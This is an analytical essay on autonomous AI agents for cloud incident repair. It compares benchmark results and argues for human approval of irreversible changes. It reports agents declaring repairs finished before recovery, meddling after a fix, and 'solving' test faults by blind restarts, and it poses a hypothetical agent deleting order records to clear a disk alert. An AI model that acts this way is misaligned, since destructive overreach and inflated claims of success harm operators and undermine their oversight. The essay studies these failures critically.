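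Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, come close to this position. They argue that failures are so common in large cloud systems that engineers can hardly keep up if they have to decide on every alert and repair, and they built agents meant to repair live services without human intervention. The objection concerns what software could eventually do, so today's failures can't refute it, but they do indicate which decisions software can already handle alone.

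### Narrow control loops

A narrow control loop uses a few measurements to choose among a few actions. Kubernetes, software that runs programs on a group of machines, works largely this way. The shop's administrator might specify three running copies of the website. If one crashes, Kubernetes starts another. It can do this without identifying the cause of the crash, and it can check the result by counting the copies.

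The evidence that autoscalers and failover programs work is mostly indirect. Companies run very large services on them, and AWS still called its DNS automation crucial after it caused an outage. Restarting a copy of a website unnecessarily also does little harm.

Such loops can still cause trouble together. *SREGym* (Clark, Su et al., 2026) reproduces a failure in a hotel booking application whose parts wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply and then retry up to 30 times. A brief load on the processors makes requests time out. Retrying works well when a single message is lost, but here the retries keep the application overloaded after the original load has gone. The application receives 3,000 requests a second, which would become 93,000 attempts if every request used all its retries.

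### Agents for open-ended repair

Finding out why customers can't log in is harder to automate, because the cause may be in the website, the database, the network or a disk. Operations agents are meant for such problems.

In 2024 Zhang, Yang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, reused Kephart and Chess's title, *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, and asked whether language models could make that vision a reality. They tested agents on Sock Shop, a demonstration shopping website. Each part of the site, such as the catalogue or the payment service, had an agent that planned commands, ran them and checked the results. A manager agent above them could take a goal, such as a response time under 200 milliseconds, and divide it into tasks. The researchers then introduced faults and reported that the system reached the third level of their own five-level scale of autonomy. It detected problems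 and followed specific instructions well, but was less good at finding and fixing the causes of problems.

Larger tests followed in 2025. AIOpsLab, from Microsoft Research, runs applications under artificial traffic and injects faults into them (*RIVA*, 2026). It sets separate tasks for detecting a failure, locating it, explaining its cause and repairing it. Using the language model GPT-4o, STRATUS detected 90.6 percent of failures, located 51.2 percent, explained 34.6 percent and repaired 69.2 percent (9 of 13). The repair rate can exceed the explanation rate because some repairs work without knowing the cause. For example, moving work off a faulty machine helps whichever part has broken.

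IBM's ITBench contained 102 scenarios modelled on real IT work. Jha and colleagues (2025) reported in *ITBench* that agents resolved 11.4 percent of the reliability scenarios, 25.2 percent of those on security and compliance, and 25.8 percent of those on costs. Chen and colleagues' STRATUS later solved 9 of 18 repair problems from this test. It solved eight of them by restarting the failed programs one after another, which happened to remove the artificial fault. Chen and colleagues admit that this might not work on a real misconfiguration or a broken disk. Clark and colleagues add that a simple loop that restarts programs could "solve" the same number.

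### How STRATUS undoes its mistakes

STRATUS measures how badly a system is doing with a severity score:

severity = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L.

A is the number of active alerts, V the number of violated service agreements and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite.

Before a repair, STRATUS records the system's state. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures severity again. If severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest. In one of the researchers' examples, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 while the servers are off, then lowers it to 11 when they return, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, a faulty version raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS restores the old version.

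Each attempt therefore either leaves severity no higher than before or ends with the system back in its earlier state, so severity between attempts never exceeds its initial level, no matter how many attempts STRATUS makes. The proof assumes that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time. To satisfy the first assumption, STRATUS rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

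Chen and colleagues tested how much the undo function contributed on the 13 AIOpsLab repairs.

| Version of STRATUS, with GPT-4o | Problems repaired |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |
| Several attempts, without undo | 3 of 13 |
| Several attempts, with undo | 9 of 13 |

STRATUS's first repair plan was usually wrong, and a failed repair often left the system it was repairing harder to fix. STRATUS succeeded mostly by undoing its mistakes, so its results support autonomous repair only where changes can be undone.

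Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a rollback may not be enough when a change affects an application's own data or anything outside the system, such as a confirmation email. The severity score also covers only what somebody monitors. Suppose an agent deletes last year's orders to free disk space, and the rules against destructive actions, which the researchers say may be imperfect, fail to block the command. STRATUS would keep the change because the disk alert clears and the severity score falls.

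### The results of 2026

The SREGym benchmark, released in May 2026, has 90 problems, including hardware faults, overload and several failures at once. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both diagnosed and repaired 60.7 percent of them. When Clark and colleagues added unrelated disturbances, such as a program that briefly crashed and recovered, its score fell to 53.7 percent. Agents tended to assume that the first plausible anomaly was the cause, even when it was one of these disturbances.

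They also did worse on kinds of failure that earlier tests lacked. Claude Code scored 60.8 percent on problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, but only 28.2 percent on the new kinds. The lower score is unreliable because there were only 13 new problems, and it rose to 48.7 percent when the researchers added disturbances. In one of these problems, the researchers made disk reads fail intermittently. In every run they examined, Claude Code and STRATUS blamed the application's software and never suggested checking the disk.

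*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a harder task. Around 60 faults arrived within an hour, each lasting 4 to 12 minutes, with about six active at any time. Every two minutes, an agent received the history of alerts and could act. The points for each fault were split equally between linking alerts to it, locating it and repairing it. The best score was 41.3 out of 100, from Keep-agent with the model Kimi K2.5. Almost all the points came from the first two steps, since no method repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults in time.

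A set of fixed rules with no language model made the most repairs and came second overall. The rules also increased slow or failed service by 11 percent compared with doing nothing, and one agent increased it by about 50 percent. As the faults accumulated, several agents filed many more incident reports but took hardly any more action. One went from about 13 reports per two-minute round to 152, far more than any administrator could read.

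Tian and colleagues deliberately set an unrealistically high fault rate, and they didn't test the strongest models. One agent handled none of the faults from start to finish in the full test, but handled 16.7 percent when a run had only five faults. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, but the lighter load probably helped.

Fu, Drabla and colleagues report the newest results in *Incident-Arena* (October 2026). They ran 3,000 trials on 20 faults in three applications: a chat service, an online shop and a business management system. Agents had an hour for each fault. An agent passed only if the service ran normally for three minutes after the agent finished, and the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the trigger, left protected data intact and stayed within the agent's permissions.

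GPT-6 Astra passed 59 percent of its trials on average and 64.3 percent at its best setting. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54 percent. There were too few tasks to rank the two with confidence.

| Test | Best result | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab repairs, 2025 | 69.2%, STRATUS with GPT-4o | All services running after the repair |
| ITBench repairs, 2025 | 50%, STRATUS with GPT-4o | The alert has cleared |
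| SREGym, May 2026 | 60.7%, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Correct diagnosis and a healthy system |
| SRE-Marathon, September 2026 | 41.3 out of 100, Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 | Linking alerts, locating faults and repairing them |
| Incident-Arena, October 2026 | 64.3%, GPT-6 Astra | A lasting repair with no forbidden side effects |

The scores look flat because the tests became harder. On the same 20 faults in Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54 percent and the older Claude Opus 5 averaged 36 percent. An argument against full autonomy that relies on a 64 percent score may therefore soon be out of date.

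People still seem to be well ahead of automated systems in at least one field, database administration. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a 2026 test in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of the problems, while the best automated method repaired 17.9 percent.

Reports from companies are more favourable. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reviews several agents in daily use. One, XiHe, assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year, identified causes with 94.6 percent accuracy and cut the time needed to identify them by about a quarter. Another, DualLane, had an agent-caused error rate of 7.1 percent after more than a year. However, companies probably see many familiar faults, while researchers choose difficult ones, and helping with a diagnosis is a smaller job than repairing a system alone. The review also warns that every such report comes from the organization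 that built the agent, and that nobody has independently reproduced the results.

### Knowing when to stop

In Incident-Arena, agents often found the right steps, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 trials they carried out every step of the researchers' own solution, yet only 59 percent of these trials passed.

About half of the remaining 672 failed because the agent declared the job finished before the service had recovered. Often the fault was gone but its damage remained, such as duplicate records or a backlog of requests. In the shop, an agent might stop a faulty update from writing every log entry twice but leave the duplicates on a nearly full disk.

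Most of the others failed a safety check, often because the agent changed something it had already fixed. In 145 trials, it moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. When agents left the system alone after a full repair, they passed 70 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent when they made further changes. Across eight models, raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the pass rate only from 39.2 to 43.8 percent, while the average cost more than doubled.

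An administrator could help here without knowing how to make the repair. They could tell the agent to continue if they saw that orders were still failing, or withdraw the agent's permission to make changes after seeing that the service was healthy. Better automatic checks might do the same, so this is only a modest argument for keeping people involved.

### What the tests leave out

Researchers have to think of a fault before they can inject it, so the tests contain few real surprises. The tests also seldom include disagreement about what the system should do. Each of the live tests above defines a healthy state for the agent to restore. None includes a conflict such as a security manager wanting to restart the orders database immediately while a sales manager wants to wait until midnight.

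A pass rate also treats all failures alike. In Incident-Arena, an agent fails a trial whether it leaves the website slightly slow or destroys protected data. SRE-Marathon improves on this by measuring how much worse the service became for users. Agents may also appear to perform well while breaking policies or skipping checks, as *Beyond Task Completion* (2025) points out. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) argues that a realistic test needs stale or conflicting information, policy checks and a requirement to recover from errors. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes risk one of its three dimensions and has 12 tasks so far.

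Agents also get little credit for holding back. Fu and colleagues compared 13 tests, and only one, ORCA-bench, fully included cases where nothing was wrong. That test uses recorded data, so the agents couldn't have damaged anything. None of the live tests gives points for handing a problem to a person. An agent that recognizes a strange fault and pages the administrator scores no better than one that guesses wrong, even though the first would save the shop a lot of money. The tests measure how well agents work alone, and may encourage developers to build agents that never ask for help.

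### What 50 failed repairs cost

Suppose a shop's system makes 1,000 repairs a month and 95 percent succeed, leaving 50 failures. If the shop can roll back each failure within five minutes, at $4 a minute in lost sales, the failures cost at most $1,000 in total. If each failure instead destroys records worth $10,000, the total is $500,000 at the same success rate.

A real system would have a mixture of reversible and irreversible repairs. Suppose 900 are reversible and 100 are not, and 5 percent of each kind fail. An administrator who decides instead of the software is wrong 1 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. The administrator also takes ten minutes to answer, which costs $40 in sales.

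| Who decides | Cost of waiting | Reversible failures | Irreversible failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, always | $0 | 45 × $20 = $900 | 5 × $10,000 = $50,000 | $50,900 |
| Administrator, always | $40,000 | 9 × $20 = $180 | 1 × $10,000 = $10,000 | $50,180 |
| Administrator, for irreversible repairs only | $4,000 | 45 × $20 = $900 | 1 × $10,000 = $10,000 | **$14,900** |

Full autonomy and full human control cost almost the same, and dividing the decisions between the system and a human costs less than a third as much. The 1 percent error rate is probably too optimistic for an administrator who gets 33 requests a day, but more realistic for one who gets three.

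The objection would be right if the software made fewer mistakes. Asking the administrator about an irreversible repair is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $40 in expected damage, which with these numbers means the software must be wrong more than 1.4 percent of the time. If its success rate rose to 99.9 percent, the administrator would make worse decisions than the software. Full autonomy would then cost about $1,000 a month, compared with about $14,000 if the administrator decided the irreversible repairs, so the shop should stop asking.

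To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1.4 percent, the shop would need 213 correct irreversible repairs in a row. At 100 a month, this would take just over two months. Until then the software should only propose repairs, since the trial is meant to establish whether it can be trusted. If it passes, someone has to give it more freedom. If the shop later replaces the model or moves to a different database, the record may no longer apply and someone may have to take that freedom back. So even a company that expects full autonomy needs adjustable autonomy on the way there.

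### Which decisions can do without people?

The case against requiring human approval is strong for fast, reversible decisions. When a copy of the website crashes, asking an administrator to approve a restart adds ten minutes of delay and probably doesn't improve the decision. If the restart doesn't help, the software can try something else. Requiring approval would also use up attention that the administrator needs for harder decisions.

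Deleting old order logs is the opposite case. The shop has hours to decide, the loss may be permanent, and perhaps only the administrator knows that the accountant wants last year's orders. Software that was better at diagnosis still wouldn't have that information, unless the shop required the accountant to record the request where the software could read it.

A company can easily misclassify a decision as reversible, because a change that can be undone at first may not stay that way. GitHub, for example, could have reversed its failover easily only until new data reached the West Coast. A rule that lets software make any reversible change should therefore specify how long the change stays reversible and who checks before that time runs out.

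A competent system might make these distinctions itself, acting alone on the website and asking about the logs. That would address much of the worry about full autonomy, but the system would then have adjustable autonomy as Scerri and colleagues use the term, because it would transfer control when another party could decide better.

Some decisions must be made quickly and can't be undone. If an attacker is copying customers' data, the shop's autonomic manager can cut the connection within a second, but the orders in progress will be lost. An administrator who answers ten minutes later can't prevent the theft. The shop has to decide beforehand how many orders it is willing to lose, and allow the manager to cut the connection if the loss stays within that limit.
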